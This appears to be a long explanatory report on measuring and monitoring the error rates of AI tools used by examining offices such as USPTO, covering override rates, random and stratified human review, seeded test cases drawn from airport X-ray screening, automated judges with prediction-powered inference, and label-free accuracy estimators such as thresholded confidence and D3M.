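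In its 2023 audit of patent classification, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reported that a USPTO official considered an application correctly routed if the examiner who received it didn't try to have it rerouted. Yet USPTO's quality checks found average error rates of 19% and 27% in the work of the two contractors who classified incoming applications. Few challenges from examiners therefore don't mean that there are few classification errors, though these figures don't show how many errors examiners missed, because not every classification error affects routing.

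Three quantities determine how often examiners override a tool. Let e be the tool's error rate, c the share of wrong outputs that examiners override and r the share of right outputs that they override:

override rate = c × e + r × (1 − e)

Very different offices can arrive at the same rate:

| Office | Tool's error rate (e) | Wrong outputs overridden (c) | Right outputs overridden (r) | Override rate | Wrong outputs accepted per 1,000 |
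|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful examiners | 2% | 80% | 2.5% | 4% | 4 |
| Poor tool, trusting examiners | 15% | 20% | 1% | 4% | 120 |
| Poor tool, examiners short of time | 10% | 32% | 1% | 4% | 68 |

The examiners in the last row are as careful as those in the first, but they have time to check only 40% of the outputs.

Watching for changes in the override rate helps only if examiners can tell right outputs from wrong ones. If c and r stay the same, the override rate rises by (c − r) times the rise in the error rate. When the error rate goes from 4% to 6%, an office with c at 80% and r at 3% gets about 1.5 extra overrides per 100 outputs. If c is only 20%, it gets about 0.3. For the mandatory labels in Allegheny County, c was 43% and r was below 34%. If r was close to 34%, ten more wrong labels per 100 would have produced only about one more override.

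### Telling a good tool from a trusting examiner

Reason codes separate tool errors from other grounds for an override. A child-welfare worker may agree that a family's risk is high and still screen out the call because another investigation has just ended. A patent examiner might choose between "wrong subject", "feature not claimed" and "code missing", and an examiner who edits a summary needs a code for changes of style. Without such codes, the office counts every override or edit as a tool error.

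Examiners don't always explain the changes they request. Of the 87,384 requested changes reviewed in the 2023 audit, 8,580 (about 10%) had no explanation. Supervisors denied another 5,899 without saying why. The auditors picked groups with many challenges, so the office as a whole may do better. USPTO staff also disagreed about whether a request to remove a C* needed a comment.

A supervisor's ruling doesn't always settle a dispute over a code. The auditors reviewed the 17 applications in their data with more than four challenges, and all of them had codes that examiners challenged repeatedly, sometimes removing a C* and later restoring it. On average, 399 days passed between the end of the first challenge and the end of the last.

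The time an examiner spends on an AI output helps show whether she checked it mainly when that time is extreme. If she accepts a summary of a 60-page application four seconds after opening it, she hasn't checked it. Otherwise, speed is a poor guide. In the food-stamp experiment, the median answer took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without. All the Munich radiologists read faster with AI, including the very experienced ones whose judgement the false marks didn't change. The office also needs to know whether the examiner was working on the file or had left it open while doing something else.

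Comparing examiners can show whether a low override rate comes from the tool or from particular people. If the software assigns similar cases at random and most examiners override 4% of outputs, an examiner who overrides almost none may be accepting outputs too readily. If everyone's rate falls in the same week, the cause is more likely a new version of the tool, a change in the cases or a heavier workload.

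Small caseloads make this comparison difficult. An examiner with five cases a week handles 65 in a quarter. Even if she overrides 4% on average, she has about a 7% chance (0.96^65) of overriding none. In an office with 1,000 such examiners, about 70 would override none in a given quarter by chance, and a manager who reprimanded them for inattention would mostly be wrong.

The strongest test is to have examiners decide a random share of cases before they see the tool's output. The software picks the cases, records the examiner's own answer, shows her the tool's answer and then lets her change her answer. Suppose her first answer differs from the tool's in 12% of these cases, but she overrides only 4% of outputs in ordinary work. Then in roughly 8% of ordinary cases, she is probably accepting an answer she wouldn't have reached alone.

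Examiners who change their answers to match the AI may be correcting a mistake or making one. In the pathology experiment, experts did this 67 times, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study that also compared answers before and after AI feedback, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

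The office can also use the first answers as a measure that doesn't depend on how much examiners trust the tool. If examiners grow complacent, they override the tool less often, but the share of first answers that differ from its output should stay near 12%. If that share rises to 18%, the tool, the cases or the examiners' own accuracy has changed. An office with 5,000 cases a week could collect first answers on 5% of them, or 250 cases. In a sample that size, a rate of 12% can vary by about 4 points in either direction by chance, so a change of that size would take several weeks to confirm. The office also loses the time the tool would have saved on those cases.

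A disagreement between an examiner and the tool doesn't show which of them was wrong. In the Singapore study *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. Counting every disagreement as a tool error would have mislabeled more than half of them. A qualified reviewer therefore has to decide who was right in at least a sample of disagreements.

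### Documents that the search never returned

All of these methods start with an output that the examiner can accept or reject. When a search tool omits the old Italian patent that describes the ice cream maker, she has nothing to override. When an AI misses a tumour, the radiologist still has it somewhere on the screen, but the readers in the 2026 mammography study found far fewer tumours in such cases. Many of the Munich radiologists worried little about aneurysms that the AI might miss, because they assumed that its makers had tuned it to find nearly everything.

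The patent examiner will notice that the tool missed the Italian patent only if she remembers it from another case, finds it in her own search, or sees it cited by someone else. Her own searches are the most dependable of these. The office can record which documents examiners end up citing and check how many the tool had returned.

But that measure is highest when examiners stop searching without the tool. In the earlier example, the collection held eight relevant documents and the tool returned five, so its true recall was 62.5%. If the examiner searches without the tool and finds two of the missing three, the office knows of seven relevant documents, and the tool appears to have found 71% of them. If she trusts the tool and stops after reading its list, the office knows of only five, and the tool appears to have found 100%. The office should therefore also track how many searches examiners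 run without the tool, because any apparent improvement in recall is doubtful if that number has dropped.

### Forms and flags that cost too much time

Reporting an error usually takes an examiner more effort than quietly fixing it. Some patent examiners said the challenge process was inefficient and took too much of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Rao and colleagues list the burden on users as an open question in monitoring.

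Override rates based on forms can understate the problems examiners notice, because examiners may not fill in a form for each one. Suppose they notice problems in 300 of 5,000 outputs a week but fill in the form for only 100. The office records an override rate of 2%, although the examiners noticed problems in 6% of outputs. If a busy month cuts the number of forms to 75 a week, the tool will seem to have improved even if examiners notice just as many problems.

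It's better to record corrections as part of the work. When an examiner changes a code or edits a summary, the software can keep both versions and prompt her to select one reason. The office can then request a fuller explanation for a small random sample of corrections, and allow time for it. The 2023 audit recommended making the software check that examiners enter comments. That would prevent empty fields, but an examiner in a hurry could still type only a full stop.

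Flags also take time to read, and examiners who see too many false ones can develop flag fatigue and stop reading them. According to AuntMinnie, mammograms with four or more AI prompts took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for those with none, though some of the difference may reflect harder images. False flags can also create unnecessary work. In the Munich study, inexperienced readers recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for the falsely marked spots, up from 9 without the marks. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so an accepted flag doesn't prove that the examiner agreed with it.

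If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, the simple rule from the brain-bleed test would produce 385 flags per 1,000 outputs, of which about 38 would be right. At two minutes a flag, examiners would spend nearly 13 hours checking them, or about 20 minutes for each error found. If they got tired and skipped half the flags at random, they would find only about 19 of the 50 errors, even though the flagging system's measured sensitivity would still be 77%. To notice this, the office has to record what examiners do with each flag. If examiners dismiss more flags while spending less time on each, the office should raise the threshold to send them fewer flags.

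## Measuring the true error rate with reviewed and seeded cases

Input tests, flags and overrides can suggest that a tool is getting worse, but an office can't calculate an error rate from them. To do that, it needs qualified people to check a share of the outputs, including ones nobody doubted. Checking every output would use up much of the time the tool saves, so the office has to decide how many to check, and which.

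### How many cases to review

The simplest sound method is to let software pick outputs at random, so that each has the same chance of selection. The error rate among the reviewed cases is then an estimate of the rate among all cases, and the office can work out how far off it might be. If p is the expected error rate and m is the margin the office will tolerate, the number of cases to review is

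n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, so about 95 of every 100 such samples would give an estimate within the margin of the true rate. To estimate an error rate of 5% to within two percentage points, the office needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02², or about 456 reviewed cases. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the number to about 1,825.

The number of reviews needed hardly depends on the size of the office. An office with 5,000 cases a week has to review 456 of them, or 9%. An office with 50,000 needs nearly the same number, which is under 1% of its cases. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take about 150 hours in either office, so sampling is a much heavier burden on the small one.

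Even with 456 reviews a week, the office can't reliably detect a rise in the error rate from 4% to 6% in the week it happens, because each week's estimate can be off by about two percentage points. The office has to combine several weeks of results.

The formula doesn't work when reviewers find no errors, since p = 0 gives a margin of zero. Suppose 100 reviewed cases are all correct. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of this would be 0.97^100, or about 5%, so a rate of 3% is still just plausible. In the office with 5,000 cases, that would be 150 wrong outputs a week. As a rule of thumb, the error rate could be as high as 3 ÷ n after n cases without an error, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such cases.

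USPTO runs one of the larger review programmes. Each year its quality assurance office reviews about 12,000 randomly chosen office actions (the letters that tell applicants what the examiner has decided), or about 1% of the total, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The reviewers judge examiners' decisions rather than the outputs of AI tools, but the margin of error is calculated the same way for both. They find at least one legal error in roughly a fifth of the actions. At that rate, a full year of reviews gives a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, while one week's 230 reviews give about 5 points. Each of USPTO's nine technology centres accounts for about 26 reviews a week, which give a margin of about 15 points. A programme of this size measures yearly quality precisely, but it could take months to reveal a moderate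 fault in one field.

### Reviewing more of the risky cases

In a random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on correct outputs. An office can instead draw more cases from a group where it expects errors, such as outputs with low confidence, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose reviewers check 200 random cases from each of two groups:

| Group | Cases that week | Reviewed | Wrong | Error rate |
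|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 500 | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| All others | 4,500 | 200 | 4 | 2% |

Adding the rows gives 54 errors in 400 cases, or 13.5%, which is far too high because low-confidence cases make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the work. The office has to weight each group by its share of all cases:

overall error rate = 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.3%

The margin is about two points, much the same as for a simple random sample of 400, but reviewers now have 54 wrong outputs to correct instead of about 17. But if 350 of the 400 reviews went to the low-confidence group, only 50 would be left for the other 90% of the work, and the margin would grow to about 3.5 points.

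In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) used this method on test images from airport X-ray machines. Security officers had missed only about one image in ten, too few to study, so the researchers made missed images a quarter of their sample and corrected the results.

The correction works only if every case had some chance of selection and the office knows what that chance was. USPTO also reviews some approved applications that belong to long chains of related filings. In its August 2025 audit of the review programme, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reported that these targeted reviews found errors in almost 39% of cases. USPTO left the results out of its annual reports because it had not selected the cases statistically, and the 39% rate does not represent patents in general. If USPTO had drawn the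 cases at random from within that group and recorded the group's size, it could have included them with the correct weight.

### Second reviews

Reviewers make mistakes too, and rechecking only one kind of verdict can make the measured error rate less accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reviewed outputs are wrong, a true rate of 5.0%. Reviewers miss 10 of these and wrongly reject 19 correct outputs, so they report 59 errors, or 5.9%. Supervisors then recheck only the rejected outputs and clear the 19. The reported rate falls to 4.0%, which is slightly further from the true rate, because the 10 missed errors are among the accepted outputs, which nobody rechecked.

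USPTO's second checks were lopsided in this way. When a reviewer found that an office action broke a legal requirement, at least three other people looked at the finding, and more did if the examiner's technology centre objected. When the reviewer found no violation, which happened about 82% of the time, nobody had to check the finding, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had done so in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. GAO identified 41 reviews whose outcomes managers later reversed, and 39 of the reversals changed an error to a pass. The formal record included no reason for 30 of the 41. These reversals can't have moved the published rates much, since the office completed roughly 40,000 reviews in that time. Errors that reviewers overlooked, which nobody was counting, could have had a larger effect.

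The office's procedure for finding lenient reviewers could not identify any. Managers were supposed to audit any reviewer whose rate of finding violations was more than three standard deviations from the average. But the average was so low that three standard deviations below it was a negative number, so no reviewer's rate could fall below that threshold. One reviewer found 3 violations of the rule against obvious inventions in 231 office actions, compared with the 25 expected at the average rate of about 11%. Eight of the 62 reviewers had unusually low rates in at least two of the three years, and the office audited none of them.

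A limit based on how much one reviewer's count varies by chance would have worked. For 231 actions at 11%, the standard deviation is √(231 × 0.11 × 0.89), or about 4.8 violations, so the lower limit is about 11, well above the reviewer's count of 3. An audit would show whether the reviewer just had easier cases.

In a blind second review, the software sends some of the reviewed cases, passes and failures alike, to another reviewer who can't see the original verdict. A third person settles any disagreement. The overlap between the two reviewers also gives an estimate of the errors that both missed:

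total errors ≈ errors found by A × errors found by B ÷ errors found by both

If Ann finds 40 errors, Ben finds 36, and 30 are the same, then Ben found 75% of Ann's errors. If he also found 75% of all errors, there are 36 ÷ 0.75, or 48, in total. Together they found 46, so they both missed about two. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that Ann and Ben miss errors independently, and subtle errors are hard for everyone to find.

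### How reviews can hide errors

USPTO supervisors separately review individual examiners' work to rate them, and GAO found several ways these reviews make the work look better than it is. The guidance lets supervisors review any finished work, regardless of how it was selected. One examiner said their supervisor let them choose which actions to submit for review, so they took care with those. Supervisors can also treat a clear error as a coaching matter and leave it out of the examiner's error rate. If one action contains five errors, they count as a single error.

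The worst flaw is that USPTO divides the number of reviews with errors by all the actions the examiner issued that year, not by the number reviewed. An examiner issues about 140 actions a year on average, and the supervisor has to review at least eight. If the supervisor reviews only eight and all of them contain clear errors, the examiner's calculated error rate is 8/140, or 5.7%, which is within the 6.49% limit for passing.

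In effect, the calculation treats every unreviewed action as correct. If an office reviewed 400 of an AI tool's 5,000 outputs and found 20 errors, the same mistake would lead it to report an error rate of 0.4% (20/5,000) when its best estimate should be 5% (20/400).

The published rate also depends on which errors the office counts. USPTO reports compliance with four legal requirements separately, and in fiscal year 2023 each rate was between 92% and 98%. Only 84% of patents met all four. None of these figures includes double patenting, where an applicant gets a second patent on the same invention or an obvious variation of it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General calculated that counting double patenting would raise the error rate for applications that build on earlier filings from about 17% to about 25%.

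Reviewers sometimes correctly spot an error and nobody acts on it. The Inspector General's auditors sampled 65 office actions in which reviewers had identified errors, and found that supervisors had failed to correct 23. They estimated that about 35% of such errors went uncorrected, with a margin of 9.8 points at 90% confidence. A sample of 65 is good enough for a problem that common, but for a tool with a 5% error rate it would give a margin of about 5 points, as large as the rate itself.

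USPTO agreed with the recommendations in both audits. GAO reissued its audit in September 2025 and lists all eight of its recommendations as open on the audit's web page.

### Seeing the tool's answer first

Wrong suggestions halved caseworkers' accuracy in the food-stamp experiment, and reviewers can be misled in the same way. Suppose a reviewer would find 80% of a tool's errors without seeing its answers, but finds only 50% after seeing them. A tool with a 5% error rate would then appear to have a 2.5% error rate. If reviewers come to trust the tool more over the year, the measured rate will fall further, and the office could easily mistake that for an improvement.

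The reviewer can assign her own classification code, or run her own search, before the software shows her the tool's result. A summary is harder because she has to read it to judge it. She can still read the application first and list the features that a good summary must mention, which gives her a fair chance of noticing an omission when she opens the draft.

### Reviewing only what people dispute

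An office that reviews only overridden outputs, because somebody has already objected to them, will underestimate the error rate. In the earlier example of a poor tool with trusting examiners, 150 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, and examiners override 30 of those plus about 8 correct ones. If the office reviews only the overrides, it confirms 30 errors and concludes that the tool is wrong 3% of the time. The other 120 errors are among the outputs that examiners accepted. A random sample of 100 accepted outputs would contain about 12 of them, enough to reveal a serious problem.

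Appeals are a more extreme case of the same problem. They come from people with a reason to complain, so a claimant wrongly refused a benefit may appeal, but one wrongly paid probably won't. Competitors challenge fewer than 1% of US patents before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within USPTO. According to GAO, about a third of the patents in proceedings that ended in fiscal year 2023 lost some or all of their claims. Because challengers choose which patents are worth fighting over, this figure doesn't show that a third of all patents are invalid or that the rest are sound. The results also come far too late to reveal a fault in a tool, which the office may have replaced by then.

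Appeals can still supply good test material. A USPTO study that GAO describes found that, in most of these disputes, the challenger relied on earlier documents that the original examiner had never seen. A search should have found each of these documents, so the office can run today's search tool on the original application and see whether it returns them.

### Planted weapons in airport X-rays

Such cases are called seeded cases, and airports have used them on a very large scale. Real bombs are so rare in luggage that a security officer could work for years without anyone knowing whether she would notice one. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag and shows the officer a message if she misses it.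 The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later* (Schwaninger and Wales) traces it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of whether the scores measure real performance. It covers about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after roughly 100 images per officer, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. The study also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers with better scores were more likely to pass the covert tests, but the scores were higher than the covert results. An office's own seeded cases can likewise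 show that performance has changed, but they probably make it look better than it is.

One likely reason is that planted images can look artificial. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, professional officers rated 600 of them and saw image faults or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 34%. The figure was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons projected into a bag. A made-up benefit claim could also look artificial if it had an address that doesn't exist or a suspiciously tidy medical history, so old real cases with settled answers are safer to use.

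Airports test security officers by adding images of false weapons to the images of bags they inspect. An examining office can similarly show an examiner deliberately wrong outputs and measure the share that she overrides. This share, the quantity c in the override formula, is otherwise very hard to measure. But the software must remove each planted error before she issues a decision, much as officers have to look at the bag again without the false weapon. Examiners may also come to think of errors as tests. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who only ever meet planted threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contained no planted image.

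### A fixed test set for a live tool

To test the tool itself, the office can use seeded cases as the fixed inputs it sends every night to detect version changes, and compare the outputs with the known answers. If a fault makes the tool fail on a share f of cases, the chance that k independent seeded cases include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a fault affects 10% of cases, 20 seeded cases have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of exposing it. If it affects 1%, the chance is only 18%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 seeded cases.

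Repeating the test helps detect faults that occur at random, because each run is a new chance to encounter them. If 1% of requests fail at random, perhaps because one server is faulty, running 20 cases a day for five days gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. Repetition doesn't help if the tool fails on all applications with handwritten pages and no seeded case has one, even if the office runs the set every day for a year.

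Test cases can also easily lose their independence. Twenty cases about ice cream makers are closer to one test than to twenty. The 2025 routing fault at Anthropic tended to keep a user on the wrong server, so 20 test questions in one session could all have gone to the same server. The office should send each question as a separate request, by the same route as examiners' requests.

The calculation assumes that a tool with no fault gets every seeded case right. If it normally gets 5% of them wrong, a run of 20 will contain at least one error about 64% of the time even when the tool is working as usual. The office can use only cases that the tool has answered correctly many times, but it will then learn little about how the tool handles difficult ones. Alternatively, it can keep the difficult cases and compare each day's score with the usual score.

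A fixed test set also becomes outdated. If applications for drone batteries double and the set contains none, the tool can handle them badly without its score falling. If the classification scheme changes, the answer key becomes wrong, and a tool that still uses the old codes gets full marks. Staff may also adjust the prompt until the tool gets the test cases right, which raises the score but may not improve its work on other applications. At the airport, the share of planted weapons that officers caught rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

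That airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy ones once the average score approaches 90%, because scores near the maximum don't separate good officers from very good ones. Reaching the same reliability took 93 images per officer at the start and 189 by the last six months. An office that replaces easy cases with harder ones will see its score drop on the day of the change, so it should run both sets side by side for a few weeks. Recent reviewed cases are a good source of replacements.

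### Using an automated judge to stretch the reviews

Human review is accurate but expensive. An automated judge, such as a second language model that marks each output right or wrong, can score every case cheaply but is often mistaken. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. The judge scores everything, people review a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the judge is:

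estimated error rate = reviewers' rate on the sample + w × (judge's rate on the other cases − judge's rate on the sample)

The weight w sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. At zero, the office ignores the judge altogether. Suppose reviewers check 400 of 5,000 outputs:

| | Reviewed sample (400) | Other cases (4,600) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' error rate | 5% (20 wrong) | unknown |
| Judge's error rate | 8.5% (34 marked wrong) | 8% (368 marked wrong) |

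Using the judge alone, the office would estimate an error rate of about 8%. On the sample, the judge's figure is 3.5 points too high (8.5% instead of 5%). With w = 1, the office subtracts the full 3.5 points and gets 5% + (8% − 8.5%) = 4.5%.

This removes the judge's bias, but it may not make the estimate more precise. Suppose the judge caught 16 of the 20 real errors and also rejected 18 correct outputs. Its verdicts would then differ from the reviewers' in 22 cases, more than the number of real errors. The margin of error would be about 2.4 points, while the office would get 2.1 points from the reviewed sample alone.

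A smaller weight fixes this. With n reviewed cases and N others, the best value is

w = covariance of the judge's and reviewers' verdicts ÷ ((1 + n/N) × variance of the judge's verdicts)

The covariance measures how closely the two sets of verdicts vary together, so a better judge gets a larger weight. Here w is about 0.42, which makes the estimate 4.8% and shrinks the margin to about 1.8 points. To get that margin from reviews alone, the office would have to check nearly 590 cases instead of 400.

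Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned this into a continuous monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. The monitor sets the weight from earlier data and raises an alarm when the running average error rate is very probably above a limit. At each step, it received one case with a known answer and 15 without. In one test, a small language model answered exam-style questions, and from step 200 the researchers gave it questions chosen to be too hard for it. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the same kind of monitor without a judge.

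That shortens the 250-step delay by 30 steps, or 12%, a useful but modest gain. The choice of judge mattered more. The alarm came at about step 450 with the best judge, GPT-4.1, and at about step 509 with the weakest. In an image test, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760 with a judge and 800 without one.

These were simulations on public test questions and images, with faults that the researchers introduced. They accepted a fairly high risk of a false alarm, up to 25% over a whole run in the default settings. Zhang and colleagues describe prediction-powered inference as unexplored for monitoring deployed models, apart from a 2025 method by Csillag and colleagues that uses it to detect sudden changes. Neither method has a published record of use in an examining office.

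The method is especially useful to an office that rents its judge from a vendor. If the judge gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased, because each new batch of reviewed cases corrects for the judge's current errors. The office therefore has to keep reviewing cases even after the judge seems good enough. It also has to keep the reviews blind, because reviewers who have adopted the tool's mistakes will mark the judge wrong for catching them.

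## Estimating accuracy before the correct answers are known

An office with 5,000 cases a week needs several weeks of reviews to notice a rise in the tool's error rate from 4% to 6%. But it already has every input and output, and often a confidence score for each output. Several methods use this information to estimate the tool's current accuracy. Each method assumes that something the office learned from older reviewed cases still holds, such as how often an output with 90% confidence is right.

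### Averaging the confidence scores

Suppose a tool classifies four applications with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. If the scores are calibrated, their average is the expected accuracy:

(0.95 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.60) ÷ 4 = 0.79

The estimate is useful only for large batches, since the tool can't get exactly 79% of four outputs right. With 5,000 outputs and the same spread of scores, chance would move the actual accuracy by only about one point in either direction, as long as the errors are independent. This margin is narrower than the one the office gets from 456 reviews, and the estimate takes almost no extra work. But the margin accounts only for chance, and the scores may be wrong.

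The tool in the earlier calibration example had an average confidence of 85.6%, but only 76% of its outputs were right. After correction, its 600 confident outputs have scores of 90% and its 400 doubtful ones have scores of 55%. If the mix then changes to 400 confident outputs and 600 doubtful ones, the estimated accuracy falls from 76% to 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 55 = 69%. Unlike a drift statistic, this estimate shows how much the change in the mix has probably reduced accuracy.

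The estimate is accurate only if outputs in each group are still correct as often as before, and this can change while the tool appears to work well. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study that followed, for nine years, seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their probabilities became less accurate. A model can also become miscalibrated when it is used in a new setting. If it was trained at a hospital where 10% of patients had sepsis, it may give risks that are too low at a hospital where 20% do.

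### Counting the outputs above a threshold

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that doesn't need calibrated scores. The office sets a threshold on old cases and counts how many new outputs exceed it:

1. Take 1,000 reviewed cases. Suppose the tool was right on 920 of them.
2. Find the confidence score that exactly 920 of the outputs exceed. Suppose it is 0.62.
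3. Count the share of this week's outputs that score above 0.62. If 4,350 of 5,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 87%.

Some outputs above the threshold are wrong, and some below it are right. In the old cases, 60 wrong outputs may have scored above 0.62 and 60 right ones below it. The way the office chose the threshold makes these two groups equal in size, and the method assumes that they stay equal among the new cases. The method still works if the tool has always been overconfident, because inflated scores lead to a higher threshold.

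In tests on public image and language data, Garg and colleagues found that this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also proved that the method fails under some kinds of change in the data.

### When the tool gives no confidence score

Drafted text often comes without a usable confidence score. The office can instead have an automated judge mark all the drafts, if it has already compared the judge with human reviewers. Let j be the share of outputs that the judge marks wrong, s the share of wrong outputs it catches and f the share of right outputs it rejects. The tool's error rate e is then

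e = (j − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose the judge marks 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones as wrong. Last quarter the tool's error rate was 5%, and the judge marked 8.75% of outputs wrong. This week it marks 12.5% wrong, so the estimated error rate is (12.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) = 10%. Subtracting the 3.75-point gap between last quarter's two figures would give 8.75%, which is too low because the gap shrinks as the error rate rises.

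*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares several such corrections in a simulation where the old reviewed cases and the new ones differ in accuracy. Most became biased. The one that adjusts for the judge's two error rates stayed unbiased, but the simulation held those rates constant. In practice they could change, for example if a vendor updates the judge.

### How far off the estimates are

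Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, compared several accuracy estimators under a real change in the source of the images. They trained a model on one collection of images to recognise seven skin conditions, calibrated the estimators on other images from that collection, and then estimated the model's accuracy on seven collections from elsewhere. They had the correct diagnoses, so they could measure each estimate's error.

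| Method | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average of the raw confidence scores | 20.8 |
| Average after subtracting the gap found on the old images | 15.3 |
| Average after temperature scaling | 11.0 |
| Thresholded confidence | 8.3 |
| Thresholded confidence, with a separate threshold for each diagnosis | 6.0 |
| Combination of three estimators | 3.9 |

Separate thresholds helped because models tend to be overconfident when predicting common conditions and underconfident when predicting rare ones. The combination did best, but Li and colleagues used different combinations for different tasks. An office would have to choose one before it knew the correct answers, and might pick a worse one.

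Even estimates that are off by an average of 3.9 points are too imprecise to show a rise in the error rate from 4% to 6%. They may be more accurate in ordinary use, because most offices see smaller changes from week to week than a move to another hospital. The estimates are better suited to detecting a serious fault, such as a fall in accuracy from 95% to 75%, than a gradual decline.

Estimates of what a tool misses are much less reliable than estimates of its overall accuracy. Across the skin images and two sets of everyday photographs, the combined method's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 3.1 points. Its estimates were off by 15.8 points for recall, the share of each class's images that the model found, and by 24.1 points for precision. A hospital therefore can't rely on a good estimate of overall accuracy to learn how many melanomas its tool is missing.

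### Models that fit the old cases equally well

Another approach is to look for disagreement between models. Suppose every batch ice cream machine in the old applications had both a rotating container and a cooling medium. One model may have learned to recognise the container and another the cooling medium. Both give the right code for every old application, so the office can't use those applications to tell which model learned the better rule. When applicants later claim machines with a rotating container but no cooling medium, the two models disagree.

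If each case has only one correct answer, at least one of the models is wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 12% of new cases, their error rates add up to at least 12%, so at least one model is wrong on 6% or more. Agreement doesn't show that either model is right, because both can make the same mistake, as the checkers did on the hardest brain scans.

### What D3M compares

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which uses this idea to raise an alarm but doesn't estimate accuracy. D3M is designed to ignore a change in the cases if it doesn't make the tool less accurate. It has three stages.

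The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each possible answer. The average over that range determines the tool's normal answer. The software can then sample from the range to produce many alternative sets of answers without retraining the model. Each sample is meant to behave like another model that fits the training data about as well.

Calibration: the software draws a batch of, say, 50 cases that resemble the training data but that the model hasn't learned from. It generates 5,000 alternative sets of answers to the batch, and for each set calculates

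disagreement = answers that differ from the tool's normal ones ÷ cases in the batch

The office records only the highest of the 5,000 results for each batch, and does this for 1,000 batches. The resulting 1,000 figures show how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed, and the office can calculate them without knowing the correct answers.

In use, D3M takes 50 new cases and finds their highest disagreement in the same way. It raises an alarm if the result falls within the top 10% of the 1,000 figures from the old batches. For example, if 90% of the old batches had a highest disagreement below 20% and the new batch reaches 28%, D3M raises an alarm.

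The software needs neither the training data nor the correct answers during use, which helps an office that has to delete old records for privacy. But someone has to build the special last layer into the model, so an office that rents a closed tool can't add D3M to it. The method also depends on the tool's confidence, because the software draws each alternative answer according to the model's probabilities. An output with 60% confidence gets a different answer in roughly 40% of the draws, but a wrong output with high confidence rarely gets one.

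### What D3M guarantees

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised version of D3M, which searches all the models that fit the training data for the one that disagrees most with the tool. The proofs cover tools that choose between two answers, and they assume that the rule that determines the correct answer stays the same.

If the tool's errors rise while the correct rule stays the same, at least one model that fits the old data will disagree with the tool more often on the new cases than on the old ones. This is because the correct rule itself fits the old data, and it disagrees with the tool whenever the tool makes an error.

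More disagreement doesn't prove that the tool is making more errors, because a model can disagree with the tool on new cases where the tool is right. The paper gives a condition under which it would be proof, but no real change can meet that condition. Disagreement would have to rise by more than twice κ, where κ is a limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between the old and new cases. Disagreement is such an event, so it can't rise by more than κ. An alarm from D3M is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the tool has got worse.

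The guarantee on false alarms applies when no model that fits the old data disagrees with the tool more often on the new cases. If α is the false-alarm rate that the office chose, then

false-alarm rate ≤ α + (1 − α) × C × exp(d − nε₀²)

Here n is the number of labelled training cases, d measures how flexible the type of model is, ε₀ is a margin for the difference between measured and true error, and C is a constant. With 10,000 training cases and a margin of 0.05, nε₀² is 25. For a simple model with d = 10, the extra term is negligible. With d = 30, the exponential is exp(5), or about 148, which makes the guarantee worthless because no rate can exceed 1. Large neural networks usually have a far higher d.

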